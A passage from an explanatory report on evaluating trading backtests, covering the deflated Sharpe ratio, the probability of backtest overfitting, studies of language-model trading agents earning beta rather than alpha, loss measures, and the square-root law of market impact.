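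Suppose the best of 100 trials has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.8 on five years of daily data, and the trials' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45. The hurdle $S_0$ is 0.45 × 2.53, or about 1.14. The best trial exceeds it by 0.66, about 1.5 standard errors, so its DSR is 0.93, just below the usual cutoff of 0.95. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the hurdle would have been zero and the DSR above 0.99.

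A DSR of 0.93 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio only equalled the hurdle would backtest this well about 7% of the time. It is not the probability that the strategy will make money. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent draws from one roughly normal distribution, which is only loosely true of real searches.

Its weak point is that $N$ and $V$ are hard to know. Researchers forget abandoned ideas, colleagues test variants on the same data, and anyone who starts from a published strategy benefits from trials that other people ran. None of the 18 studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed fully documented how configurations were selected.

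Recent papers handle incomplete records in different ways. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimates $V$ from seven variants of a selling rule, the only trials its researchers could rerun, although the project had also tried different ways of buying. When the trial history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026) gives ordinary performance figures, with intervals that apply only to the strategies in the study. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) has 545 logged trials and only 139 test days, so its hurdle is 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none of its strategies came close to it.

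### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another measure uses the candidates' returns directly, without a formula for the effect of luck. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines overfitting as a case where the strategy that did best in-sample, on the data used to choose it, does worse than the median candidate out-of-sample. The following steps estimate the probability of this event (PBO).

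1. Put the daily returns of all candidates in a table, with one column for each.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of consecutive blocks, often 16.
3. Use half the blocks as in-sample data and the other half as out-of-sample data. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the candidate with the best in-sample Sharpe ratio and its relative rank $\omega$ among all candidates out-of-sample, between 0 (worst) and 1 (best).
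5. Calculate $\lambda = \ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}$, which is zero or negative when the winner is at or below the median. PBO is the share of splits with $\lambda \le 0$.

If all the candidates are equally worthless, the winner's later rank is random and PBO tends to be near 0.5. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) points out that the two halves have equal length, so a fall in performance cannot be due to a difference in the amount of data. The method also works with machine-learning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) gives each trial of the training settings one column, containing its average returns on validation data.

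PBO needs the returns of every candidate, so missing trials distort it as they distort the DSR. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) notes that it applies only when someone chooses one strategy among several. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) objects that the out-of-sample halves overlap heavily, so the 12,870 splits provide much less evidence than the same number of independent splits would. PBO also measures rank instead of profit. If most candidates lose money, the chosen strategy can still rank near the top even if it later earns nothing.

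### How backtested strategies did afterwards

The best-known early evidence comes from Quantopian, an online platform where users wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In 2016, Wiecki, Campbell, Lent and Stauth compared backtests of 888 of these algorithms, beginning in 2010, with their results on data from June 2015 to February 2016. Measures such as the backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, according to the abstract in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*. The gap between backtest and later results was larger for users who had run more backtests, as expected from the theory of overfitting.

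Volatility was far more predictable. LeCompte reports in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies* that backtest volatility explained 67% of the variation in later volatility, while backtest maximum drawdown explained 34% of the variation in later maximum drawdown.

Short test periods also weaken the link between backtested and later Sharpe ratios. Over eight months, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.2, so luck would have hidden most real differences between the algorithms. The link to the amount of backtesting is stronger evidence of overfitting, because short test periods do not explain it.

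Banks' products show a similar drop. An older study of 215 strategies from 15 investment banks, summarised in LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, found a median Sharpe ratio of 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) covers 1,726 rule-based strategies that ten financial institutions marketed to pension funds and similar clients between 2009 and 2025. Liu scaled every strategy to a volatility of 10% and compared the last year before launch with the first year after it. The average return fell from 4.1% to 1.0%, equivalent to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10.

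If one strategy's backtested return in the year before launch was ten percentage points higher than another's, its live return was only about 1.4 points higher. When Liu measured live returns against the average of similar strategies, the difference shrank to about 0.3 points. Liu concludes that the backtests mostly reflected how well a whole style of investing, such as buying recent winners, had done before launch. That is mainly a failure of premise 3, that the future market resembles the past one. But a one-year return at 10% volatility has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so backtested returns would have predicted live returns poorly even if skill had persisted.

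Launch timing also mattered. Returns improved by about 0.8 points in the fifth of strategies launched when their style had been doing unusually badly, and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two fifths launched after the strongest periods. Liu also cites a regression of performance relative to peers and reads its positive coefficient as larger shortfalls after strong periods, but by the paper's own definition it means smaller ones. From these results Liu proposes subtracting about five points of expected return for each standard deviation by which a style's recent performance exceeded its average. This looks too large, because the strongest and weakest fifths would typically be nearly three standard deviations apart, while their results differed by only about five points.

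Liu's employer, an asset manager, supplied the data. The returns leave out trading costs, and the sample omits strategies that the institutions tested but never launched. An outside investor would need to count those rejected strategies as trials.

### A search that records every trial

An LLM that writes strategies can run a hundred backtests before its user sees a result, so the user may not know how many strategies were tried. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) kept count by running every valid proposal through the same backtesting program, which logged it. The LLM could build strategies only from an approved list of inputs and rules, none of which used future data. The search used data on 453 large US stocks from 2017 to 2021, and Gençay then tested the winners on data from 2022 to 2025. The backtests for both periods included commissions, spreads, market impact and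 the cost of borrowing shares.

GPT-4.1 made 100 proposals, 99 of them valid, and a few reference strategies brought the log to 102 trials. The best strategy traded against recent price moves and used trading volume as a second signal. Its hurdle was 1.21. Claude Sonnet 5 made 80 valid proposals under the same rules. The table compares the two models' best strategies with two that Gençay chose without a search.

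| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of GPT-4.1's search | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's search | 0.44 | −0.33 | 0.18 |
| Equal amounts of all stocks, held throughout | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Planted strategy that knew the next day's return | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |

GPT-4.1's best backtested strategy earned 4.7% in the four later years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%. The strategy had rightly failed the DSR check, but its PBO was only 0.01, which did not indicate a problem. PBO depends on how the strategy ranks against the other candidates. Most of them lost money, so it kept a high rank even though its own profit nearly vanished.

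Gençay repeated a shorter search five times with GPT-4.1, using 18 trials each time. All five winners returned between 26% and 33% in the later period but failed the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) test, with scores from 0.15 to 0.29. Their later Sharpe ratios, 0.59 to 0.70, were about the same as that of holding the stocks.

A further experiment used 39 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) covering stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities, with 2007 to 2016 as the search period and 2017 to 2025 as the test period. The LLM's winning strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37 in the search period and −0.23 in the test period. This time, a high PBO (0.80) had indicated overfitting in advance. The statistical tests did not reject everything, since two passive portfolios, the S&P 500 and an equal mix of all 39 funds, had Sharpe ratios in the test period that were statistically distinguishable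 from zero. A portfolio with random weights also gained 23% over those nine years, so a profit on new data proves little by itself. Gençay's own rule-based system for trading gold, tested in the same way, gained 34% in the first period and then lost 13% while gold rose 257%.

The DSR and PBO correct for choosing among many backtests but take the returns as given, so neither can detect a leak, however large. The planted strategy passed both, even though Gençay gave it the next day's return as an input. The DSR and PBO also miss errors in the backtesting software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every correction for multiple trials and still have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs.

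Gençay's stock list included few companies that had since disappeared, and the LLMs may have been trained on text about which kinds of strategy worked in the test years. Both flaws would normally make the strategies look better, so they do not explain the rejections. The results cover only two models, which worked mainly from prices and trading volume. Better models or richer data might produce more strategies that pass.

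In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay applied the hurdle during the search instead of afterwards. Of 37 searches with the hurdle, 36 reported finding nothing they could certify. All 16 searches without it reported a strategy. No strategy selected in either group had a later Sharpe ratio distinguishable from zero.

The follow-up also found that adding many mediocre near-copies to a search can lower the hurdle, because they reduce the variance $V$ faster than they raise $K(N)$. In a stress test, 30 such copies lowered the hurdle by a median of 0.18. Gençay proposes setting a minimum value for $V$ and never letting the hurdle fall.

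### Does strict correction reject good strategies?

The follow-up contained no strategy that Gençay knew to be good, so it could not measure how often the hurdle rejects good strategies. A calculation with the standard-error rule suggests that it often does. Suppose a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, which many investors would be glad to have, is tested on five years of data. If it is the only strategy tested, it needs a measured Sharpe ratio of about 0.74 to reach a DSR of 0.95, and it has about a 38% chance of doing so. If it is one of 100 independent trials whose results differ only by luck, it needs about 1.87 and has about a one in 400 chance.

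Gençay accepts the point and says that failing the test does not prove that a strategy is worthless. Even without correcting for multiple trials, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data to be two standard errors above zero. In the fund experiment, a simple trend-following strategy gained 55% over nine later years and still fell short.

Counting every trial can also be stricter than necessary. In the follow-up, about 100 trials contained only six to eight independent patterns of returns, and using an effective number of trials would have lowered the yearly hurdle by 0.19 to 0.36. Santoni and colleagues use an effective number in their DSR. Gençay keeps the full count during the search because near-copies would shrink the effective number and make the hurdle even easier to lower.

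The DSR can rank strategies well even when few of them pass the cutoff. Santoni and colleagues simulated markets in which they knew which strategies had a real advantage. The DSR ranked a real strategy above a lucky one 98.8% of the time, and their own score, which combines five tests, did so 98.9% of the time. In a test on real market data that they had specified in advance, the combined score had no significant relationship with later results. They attribute this partly to the lack of real advantages among the strategies tested. Their company uses the score in its product.

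Researchers can make a modest strategy easier to confirm by trying fewer variants. Someone who writes down one hypothesis before looking at the data faces a hurdle of zero. Strategies that make many independent bets, such as thousands of small trades a day, can also have much higher yearly Sharpe ratios and take less time to confirm. A slow strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has neither advantage, and confirming it through paper trading would take the same 11 years.

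## Price risk: market exposure, losses and changing conditions

Even a backtest that uses clean data and comes from a single honest trial can mislead, because its profit may have depended on market conditions that later change. The most common such condition is a rising market. Ignoring interest, a strategy with a beta of 1.3 and no alpha gains 26% when the market gains 20%, and loses 26% when the market falls 20%. If the backtest covers only years when the market rose, the strategy beats the market in every one of them, and its extra market exposure can be mistaken for skill.

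### Separating alpha from beta

Analysts separate alpha from beta with a regression, which fits a straight line to the daily returns of the strategy and the market:

$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta\,(r_{m,t} - r_{f,t}) + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the strategy's return on day $t$, $r_{m,t}$ the market's, $r_{f,t}$ the risk-free rate, and $\varepsilon_t$ the part of the day's return that the line does not explain. The slope is beta. The intercept is the daily alpha, and multiplying it by 252 gives a yearly figure. For the strategy above, the slope is 1.3 and the intercept zero. The regression can show this even if the market rose over the test as a whole, because prices still fall on many days in a good year.

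The estimate of alpha is imprecise. Its standard error is roughly the yearly volatility of $\varepsilon$ divided by the square root of the number of years. If that volatility is 14%, four years of data give a standard error of 7 percentage points, so an estimated alpha of 5% a year could easily be luck.

The result also depends on what the regression includes. A strategy that favors fast-growing companies earns that group's returns as well as the market's, and the difference appears as alpha in a regression on the market alone. Analysts therefore add more factors, return series for common investment styles. Wang's benchmark of trading agents, described next, uses four: the market, small companies minus large ones, growth stocks minus the market, and recent winners minus recent losers.

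### Language-model agents

In November 2026, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) applied this regression to agents built on six language models. The agents traded 56 large US stocks through the 2020 crash and rebound, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. After the close on every fifth trading day, each agent read prices, indicators and news, then chose trades that filled at the next open, with trading costs included.

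To prevent look-ahead, Wang's benchmark showed each headline only if it had appeared before the close. Wang tested a simple rule that bought after good earnings news and sold short after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date and traded at the close, the rule gained 32 basis points per trade, because many of the headlines came out that evening, after the trade. When the backtest used publication times and traded at the next open, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Wang also checked for leaks by replacing all data after a chosen day with random values. This caught all 48 planted leaks, but only when the agent traded on the chosen days.

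The table gives average returns for three of the models in runs with company names and dates hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only one such run per period.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | 17.2% | −18.6% | 12.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | 67.4% | −5.9% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.7% | −8.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | −3.7% | 7.8% |

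All six models lost less than the index in 2022 by holding about half their money in cash. In 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index by leaning toward growth stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the four factors accounted for 78% of the return, measured by the absolute size of its components. Wang also replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' trades ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th percentile expected from no skill.

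A single run could not show whether the agents had positive alpha, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The average alpha over all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so a positive average alpha is unlikely. The test probably favored the agents, because the stock list consists of today's largest companies and the models may have remembered what happened in 2020 and 2022. The results apply only to small and mid-sized models that traded large US stocks on public information with one general prompt. A more capable model, or an agent with better information, might do better.

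### Measuring possible losses

Alpha and beta describe average results, not how much an investor could lose along the way. Volatility, the most common measure of that risk, counts a 5% gain the same as a 5% loss and is a poor guide to rare, large losses. A strategy that earns a small, steady profit but loses half its value once a decade has very low volatility in any backtest that ends before the loss.

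Unlike volatility, maximum drawdown reflects a run of bad days. But it depends on a single episode, and it never shrinks as the record gets longer, so a strategy tested for one year will usually show a smaller drawdown than the same strategy tested for ten.

A portfolio's one-day value at risk at the 95% level is the threshold that its daily losses reach or exceed on 5% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days. Suppose two strategies each trade for 100 days. On its five worst days, the first loses 3%, 3.2%, 3.4%, 3.6% and 3.8%, and the second loses 3%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 22%. Both have a value at risk of 3%, because that measure doesn't depend on how far losses go beyond the threshold. Their expected shortfalls are 3.4% and 10%.

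Expected shortfall is more informative than value at risk, but it relies on very few observations, since a year of daily returns has only about 13 days in the worst 5%. Both measures describe only the days in the sample, so a calm year can make a risky strategy look safe.

Evaluators therefore also replay past crises. The simplest version applies the price moves of a crisis to today's portfolio. The S&P 500 fund fell 33.7% from its peak to its low in early 2020, so a portfolio with a beta of 1.3 would have lost about 44%. A fuller version runs the strategy through the crisis and records what it does. In Wang's replay of 2020, the agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February, 14% at its low on 23 March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. The year's return or drawdown alone would not have shown that they sold near the bottom and bought back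 late.

A replay covers only crises that have already happened, and a rule that helps in one can hurt in another. In a smaller experiment with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash. The rule reduced maximum drawdown by 18 points on average. It raised the 2022 return by 24 points but lowered the 2020 return by 25, because the market recovered quickly in 2020. Replaying only 2022 would have made the rule look like a clear improvement. A replay is also too easy if the model's training data include the crisis, since the model may have learned to avoid that fall.

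### A backtest with high alpha and a large loss

A strategy can lose money despite a high alpha. In 2025, Yu and colleagues reported a DeepSeek cryptocurrency backtest that lost 43% with an alpha of 278% and a maximum drawdown of 97%. The model traded bitcoin futures every four hours with ten times leverage, so a 10% move against a position could use up all the money set aside for it.

Large swings can lose money even when the average return is positive, because an account's growth rate falls short of its average return by roughly half the variance:

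$$g \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly return, $\sigma$ the volatility and $g$ the growth rate of the account, expressed as a logarithm. DeepSeek's volatility was 261%, or 2.61, so half the variance is 3.41, or 341 percentage points a year. A loss of 43% corresponds to a growth rate of −0.57, so the average return must have been about 2.84, or 284%. Bitcoin's own average return was close to zero that year, so the regression counted nearly all of this as alpha. The approximation is rough at such high volatility, but it accounts for the result.

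The Sharpe ratio could also have misled investors. The published figure of −0.22 matches the growth rate divided by volatility. The usual formula uses the average return instead of the growth rate, and would give about 1.1 for an account that lost nearly half its money.

Much of the alpha's size comes from leverage. Doubling every position roughly doubles alpha, beta and volatility, so a large alpha means little unless it is also large relative to volatility. Unless bitcoin's moves explain much of the volatility, the standard error of this 278% alpha is around 260 percentage points after one year, which puts the alpha only about one standard error from zero.

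The drawdown was the clearest warning sign. An account that has lost 97% must grow about 32-fold to return to its peak, and few investors would have kept the strategy running that long. Yu and colleagues also switched from one version of DeepSeek to another during the run, so the record is weak evidence about either version.

### Why patterns fade

Changing market conditions can reverse the effect of a trading strategy. In Wang's nine-asset experiment, allowing agents to sell short raised their return by 9.0 points in 2022 but lowered it by 14.4 points in 2020, when they bet against the market after the crash and it then recovered. A backtest on either year alone would have been misleading about the effect of short selling in the other.

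Other patterns fade gradually. Brogaard and Zareei (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Stock Market*, used machine learning to search past prices for trading rules. They found rules that stayed profitable on new data, but the profits shrank over the years. They interpret this decline as a sign that markets have become more efficient.

Publishing a pattern can reduce its returns, because other investors can then trade on it, and their purchases raise the price of the stocks that used to be cheap. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that earlier research had used to predict stock returns. Compared with the original studies, returns were 26% lower on data from after the original sample and 58% lower after publication. A pattern that earned 1% a month in the original study would earn 0.74% on later data and 0.42% after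 publication.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that overfitting by the original researchers could explain, and attribute the remaining 32 points to investors who learned from the papers. In support, they found that returns fell more for patterns that had looked more profitable, which would attract more money. They also found higher returns in stocks that are risky or hard to trade, where it would cost competing investors more to remove the pattern.

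Crowding, in which many investors hold the same positions, is a related problem. It reduces future profits and can also increase losses, because one investor's forced sale lowers prices for all the others. McLean and Pontiff found that portfolios built on different published patterns moved more closely together after publication. Crowding would produce this, though correlations can rise for other reasons. A backtest on data from before publication would miss this extra risk, because few others were using the strategy then.

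Machine learning may add to crowding if different models learn from the same published signals. In the study of nine strategies described below, neural networks with two to five layers had strongly correlated returns, so investors who chose different network sizes could have ended up with much the same trades.

### Nine strategies under realistic conditions

In *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, presented at the 2025 American Economic Association meeting, Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov measured how much of a typical backtested return remains after these effects. They trained nine kinds of model on up to 320 published signals for US stocks. Each month, the strategies bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest, weighting larger companies more heavily.

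They started with a conventional backtest from 2000 onward that used every signal from the beginning and ignored costs. They then used each signal only after its publication, dropped the years before 2005, and subtracted trading costs. Dropping the early years matters because trading has since become cheaper and faster, which helps competitors remove mispricing. The table shows average monthly returns after each step. Unlike the feedforward network, the LSTM (long short-term memory) network carries information forward from earlier months.

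| | Conventional backtest | Published signals only | From 2005 | After costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine strategies | 1.80% | 1.34% | 1.00% | 0.77% |
| Two-layer feedforward network | 1.90% | 0.69% | 0.41% | 0.16% |
| One-layer LSTM | 1.80% | 1.94% | 1.60% | 1.39% |
| Stock market, above the risk-free rate | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.86% | 0.86% |

The average return fell by 57%, and the declines for individual strategies ranged from 23% to 92%. The paper concludes that the move to recent years reduced returns the most, but its table shows that restricting signals to published ones reduced them by 46 basis points a month, compared with 34 for the move to recent years. The size of each effect depends partly on the order of the steps. After all the steps, most strategies had a lower Sharpe ratio than the market.

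After costs, all nine strategies had positive alphas against six common factors, and five of the alphas were statistically significant. The two LSTM strategies did best, with Sharpe ratios of 0.84 and 0.81, but much of their advantage came from the financial crisis. In 2009 they completely avoided the severe drawdowns that hit the other strategies, while a combined model avoided them in part. This may reflect a real strength, since the one-layer LSTM relied less on recent price trends, but one crisis is little evidence that it would avoid losses in the next. An investor who picks the LSTM now is also choosing the best of nine backtests, so some of its advantage may be luck.

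### Evidence that some strategies stay profitable

The 57% loss and the claim that some strategies stay profitable come from the same paper. Another draft, also by Azevedo and colleagues, reports that the best strategy earned 1.42% a month after costs, but it uses the same data and methods, so it is not independent confirmation.

The paper also contradicts Avramov, Cheng and Metzker's *Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* (2022), which found that machine-learning profits came mainly from stocks that are difficult to arbitrage and shrank considerably when very small or distressed companies were excluded. Trading costs reduced them further. Azevedo and colleagues reply that trading costs have fallen sharply over the past two decades and that their strategies give small companies little weight.

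Esakia and Goltz (2025), summarized in Systematically Biased's *What Drives the Performance of Machine Learning Factor Strategies?*, independently tested a linear model and a neural network on a small and a large set of signals. With the large set, the network's return fell from 3.63% a month in a standard backtest to 0.79% once they excluded the smallest companies, used signals only after they became public, and deducted trading costs. This 78% fall still left a return close to the 0.77% average of the nine strategies. However, they found much less benefit from complex models. Under realistic conditions, the network's advantage over the linear model was statistically insignificant with few signals and only weakly significant with many.

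In *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023) tested the usual method of forecasting returns first and then building a portfolio from the forecasts. Using data from 1981 to 2020, they found that such a portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of about 2 before trading costs but lost money after them, for an investor with $10 billion by 2020. The forecasts relied heavily on short-lived price moves in small stocks, which required constant trading. Jensen and colleagues also trained a model to choose portfolio weights directly, with trading costs included in its objective. This model put more weight on slower signals, such as a company's valuation and quality, and remained profitable after costs.

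The test includes the older decades, when stock patterns were more profitable, and three of the four researchers worked for or advised AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods. Still, they found that a model can make or lose money depending on whether it accounts for costs during training, which is useful to know when reading a backtest that subtracts costs only at the end. At every level of risk, the return Jensen and colleagues could achieve also fell as the investor's wealth grew, because larger orders move prices further.

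## Liquidity risk: the cost of turning decisions into trades

Premise 4 is that orders fill near the assumed price and at the intended size. In an invented example where this fails, a fund decides to buy 20,000 shares of a stock whose best bid is $49.97 and best ask is $50.03. The model uses the midpoint, $50.00, so the intended purchase is worth $1 million. The stock trades 2 million shares on an average day and has a daily volatility of 2%. The fund manages to buy only 19,000 shares, and the stock closes at $50.60. The table lists what the fund loses in turning its decision into trades.

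| Loss | Per share | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 2 cents | $380 |
| Half the spread | 3 cents | $570 |
| Market impact | 6.5 cents | $1,235 |
| Fees | 2 cents | $380 |
| Gain missed on 1,000 shares never bought | 60 cents | $600 |
| All | | $3,165 |

The first three rows make up the slippage. Traders call the total the implementation shortfall, the gap between the real result and that of an imaginary portfolio that bought everything at the decision price. Here it is 32 basis points of the intended purchase. A backtest with the common flat charge of 0.1% would have deducted $1,000.

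### From decision to fill

The price can move between a model's decision and the order's arrival. Random moves help as often as they hurt, so delay causes regular losses only when prices tend to move the way the model predicted, for instance because other traders act on the same news sooner. *OpenMarket* (Young, 2026) measured how quickly quotes on the prediction market Polymarket follow bitcoin's price on the exchange Binance. The Polymarket contracts pay out if bitcoin ends a 15-minute window above a set price. Their quotes followed sharp moves on Binance after a median of 347 milliseconds, so a system that needs a second to decide would usually find that the quotes had already moved.

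Young had built the system to trade on this relationship, but no version of the strategy was profitable after fees and the spread. In simulations with 1% fees and 0.5% slippage, the average attempted trade lost about 12% of the stake. Costs caused part of the loss, but the model's forecasts were also slightly worse than the probabilities implied by Polymarket's prices.

Language models are much slower. Nguyen and Pham estimate that each round of debate between cooperating LLMs takes one to three seconds, and that two rounds can cost 5 to 20 basis points in adverse price moves. This looks high for a liquid share on an ordinary day, because a share with 2% daily volatility typically moves about 3 basis points in six seconds, and the move may be favorable. The estimate is more believable just after news, when such systems often trade.

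The trader pays half the spread, here 3 cents a share, when buying and again when selling. Fees are the easiest cost to simulate because the broker and the exchange publish them in advance.

When the order reaches the market, only a limited number of shares are for sale at the best price. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) found in *The "double" square-root law* that the best price typically holds about 0.01% of a day's volume for the most heavily traded stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. For the stock in the example, that would be 200 shares, one hundredth of the order. The fund therefore splits the order into pieces and sends them over time, and the price rises as it buys. If the fund has set a limit price, the rise can also leave part of the order unfilled. The missed shares are often the ones that would have made money, because a buy order usually goes unfilled when the price has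 risen above its limit.

A short seller also pays to borrow the shares, at a yearly rate charged for as long as the position is open. At 0.5% a year, a $1 million short position held for 20 days costs about $270 in borrowing fees. At 30%, a rate that a scarce stock can reach, it costs about $16,400, or 164 basis points. The lender can also recall the shares and force the short seller to buy at a bad time. A backtest that treats all shares as free to borrow understates costs most for small and distressed companies, where Avramov and colleagues found much of the machine-learning profit.

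### Why limit orders fill at bad moments

The fund could avoid paying the spread by placing a limit order at the bid and waiting. If a seller accepts $49.97, the fund has bought 3 cents below the midpoint. But the order fills only when somebody sells, and selling is more common when the price is about to fall.

Suppose the midpoint will next move up or down by 8 cents, with equal probability. If it falls, sellers reach the fund's order every time. If it rises, the order fills in only 40% of cases before the price moves away. The order then fills 70% of the time, and the average price move among those fills is

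$$\frac{0.5 \times (-8) + 0.2 \times 8}{0.7} \approx -3.4 \text{ cents}.$$

This more than cancels the 3 cents saved. In the other 30% of cases the fund misses a rise of 8 cents. A simulation that fills every limit order at the bid would record a gain of 3 cents on each one. Traders call this adverse selection, because limit orders fill more often on bad trades than on good ones. Informed sellers cause part of it, but it would occur without them, since a wave of selling both fills the order and pushes the price down.

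The order's place in the queue makes a large difference. When several orders share a price, most exchanges fill the earliest first. If orders for 5,000 shares are already waiting at $49.97, the fund's order fills only after sellers have sold 5,000 shares to the buyers ahead of it. By then few buy orders remain at that price, and the price is likely to drop. An order at the front of the queue also fills on small, ordinary sales, so a price drop follows its fills less often.

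Daily or hourly price bars do not record the order queue, so a backtest needs a rule for deciding whether a limit order would have filled. A common rule fills a buy order if the bar's lowest price touched the limit, but this includes many orders that would still have been waiting in the queue. A stricter rule fills the order only if the price traded below the limit. Those orders would all have filled, but the rule leaves out orders that filled without the price falling further, so it makes limit orders look worse than they are.

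Market makers, the firms that quote both buying and selling prices, face the same problem. Maitrier and colleagues describe them as earning the spread while possibly losing money to price impact. The researchers also found that after a purchase, the traders who had sold the shares tended to raise their offers. A slow strategy that places limit orders competes with firms that react in milliseconds, so its orders often remain at the old price after those firms have withdrawn theirs.

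### The square-root law of market impact

Market impact was the largest loss in the table. Researchers estimate it from metaorders, the name for a large order that a trader splits into many smaller ones. On average, buying a quantity $Q$ moves the price by

$$I = Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility, $V$ the volume traded that day, and $Y$ a constant near one. With 2% volatility and $Y = 1$, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × 0.1, or 20 basis points. An order four times as large moves it by 40, not 80.

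The formula gives the price move by the end of the order. The earlier pieces filled at better prices. If the fund trades at a steady pace and the price follows the law all the way, the average cost is

$$I \int_0^1 \sqrt{u}\,du = \tfrac{2}{3}\,I,$$

where $u$ is the fraction of the order completed so far. Maitrier and colleagues found that Tokyo traders do work through their metaorders at a nearly constant pace. For the fund's 19,000 shares, 0.95% of daily volume, the final impact is 19.5 basis points and the average is 13, or the 6.5 cents in the table.

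Splitting a large order into smaller trades avoids the much higher cost of buying 20,000 shares at once from a book with 200 at the best price, but it does not remove the square-root cost. The number of pieces and the time taken hardly affect that cost, as long as the trader does not dominate the market. After the order ends, the price drifts part of the way back.

The law describes an average over many orders. In the Tokyo data, an order for 1% of daily volume typically consisted of about ten pieces, two and a half minutes apart. In those 25 minutes, a stock with 2% daily volatility moves by roughly 50 basis points even without the order. A trader therefore can't distinguish a 20-basis-point impact from normal price movement in any single purchase, and a firm can lose money to impact for months and blame bad luck.

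In the formula, cost rises in proportion to volatility, so trading becomes more expensive just when a strategy is most likely to need to sell. Suppose a fund must sell a holding equal to 10% of daily volume. At 2% volatility, the average cost is about 0.4%. If volatility triples in a crisis and volume stays the same, the cost rises to about 1.3%, not counting any widening of the spread, and a backtest with one flat charge misses this increase.

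### The evidence and what researchers dispute

The exponent of one half comes from measurement. Albert Kyle's classic economic model instead predicts that impact grows in proportion to order size. Earlier studies of real metaorders found exponents of about 0.5 to 0.6 for US shares, 0.7 for Spanish shares, 0.5 for bitcoin and just over 0.4 for some options. Most of these studies used the records of a single firm, such as a hedge fund, so nobody could tell whether the differences came from the markets or the samples.

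Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, had data on every order from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. They defined a metaorder as a run of consecutive market orders in the same direction from one trader on one day, and kept stocks with more than 100,000 metaorders. Because the exchange changed its trading system in 2015, they counted each stock separately before and after the change, which gave 2,299 estimates of the exponent.

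The exponent averaged 0.489 across stocks, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The researchers repeated the measurement on simulated prices with an exponent of exactly one half, and got the same average and a standard deviation of 0.062. Nearly all of the variation between stocks could therefore be measurement noise. The exponents of 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493. Sato and Kanazawa also found no relationship between a stock's exponent and the distribution of its order sizes or lengths, which contradicts two theories that predict one.

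This is strong evidence for the exponent on one exchange on ordinary days. The test covers orders that traders completed within a day using market orders, and it leaves out days on which a price limit or trading halt applied, so it provides little evidence about crashes. In a smaller US test, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reconstructed 1,012 metaorders in Apple shares and estimated a consistent exponent of 0.50, though with a range of 0.32 to 0.66. The square root fitted the averaged data far better than a straight line did.

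The constant $Y$ is less settled, and it matters as much for a trader's budget. The Apple study found 0.69. Sato and Kanazawa found an average of 0.842 in Tokyo, but they measured volatility as the gap between the day's highest and lowest price. For a random price path, this range is on average about 1.6 times the standard deviation, so their figure corresponds to a constant of roughly 1.3 in the formula above. Using a paper's constant with a different definition of volatility can make a cost estimate wrong by half.

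Researchers also disagree about why impact occurs. One explanation is that other traders suspect a large buyer knows something, so they raise their prices. The other is that purchases mechanically use up the available shares, regardless of who buys or why. Maitrier and colleagues tested this on 100 heavily traded Tokyo stocks and funds by shuffling traders' identities and building artificial metaorders from unrelated orders. These followed the same square-root law as the real ones, which supports the mechanical explanation.

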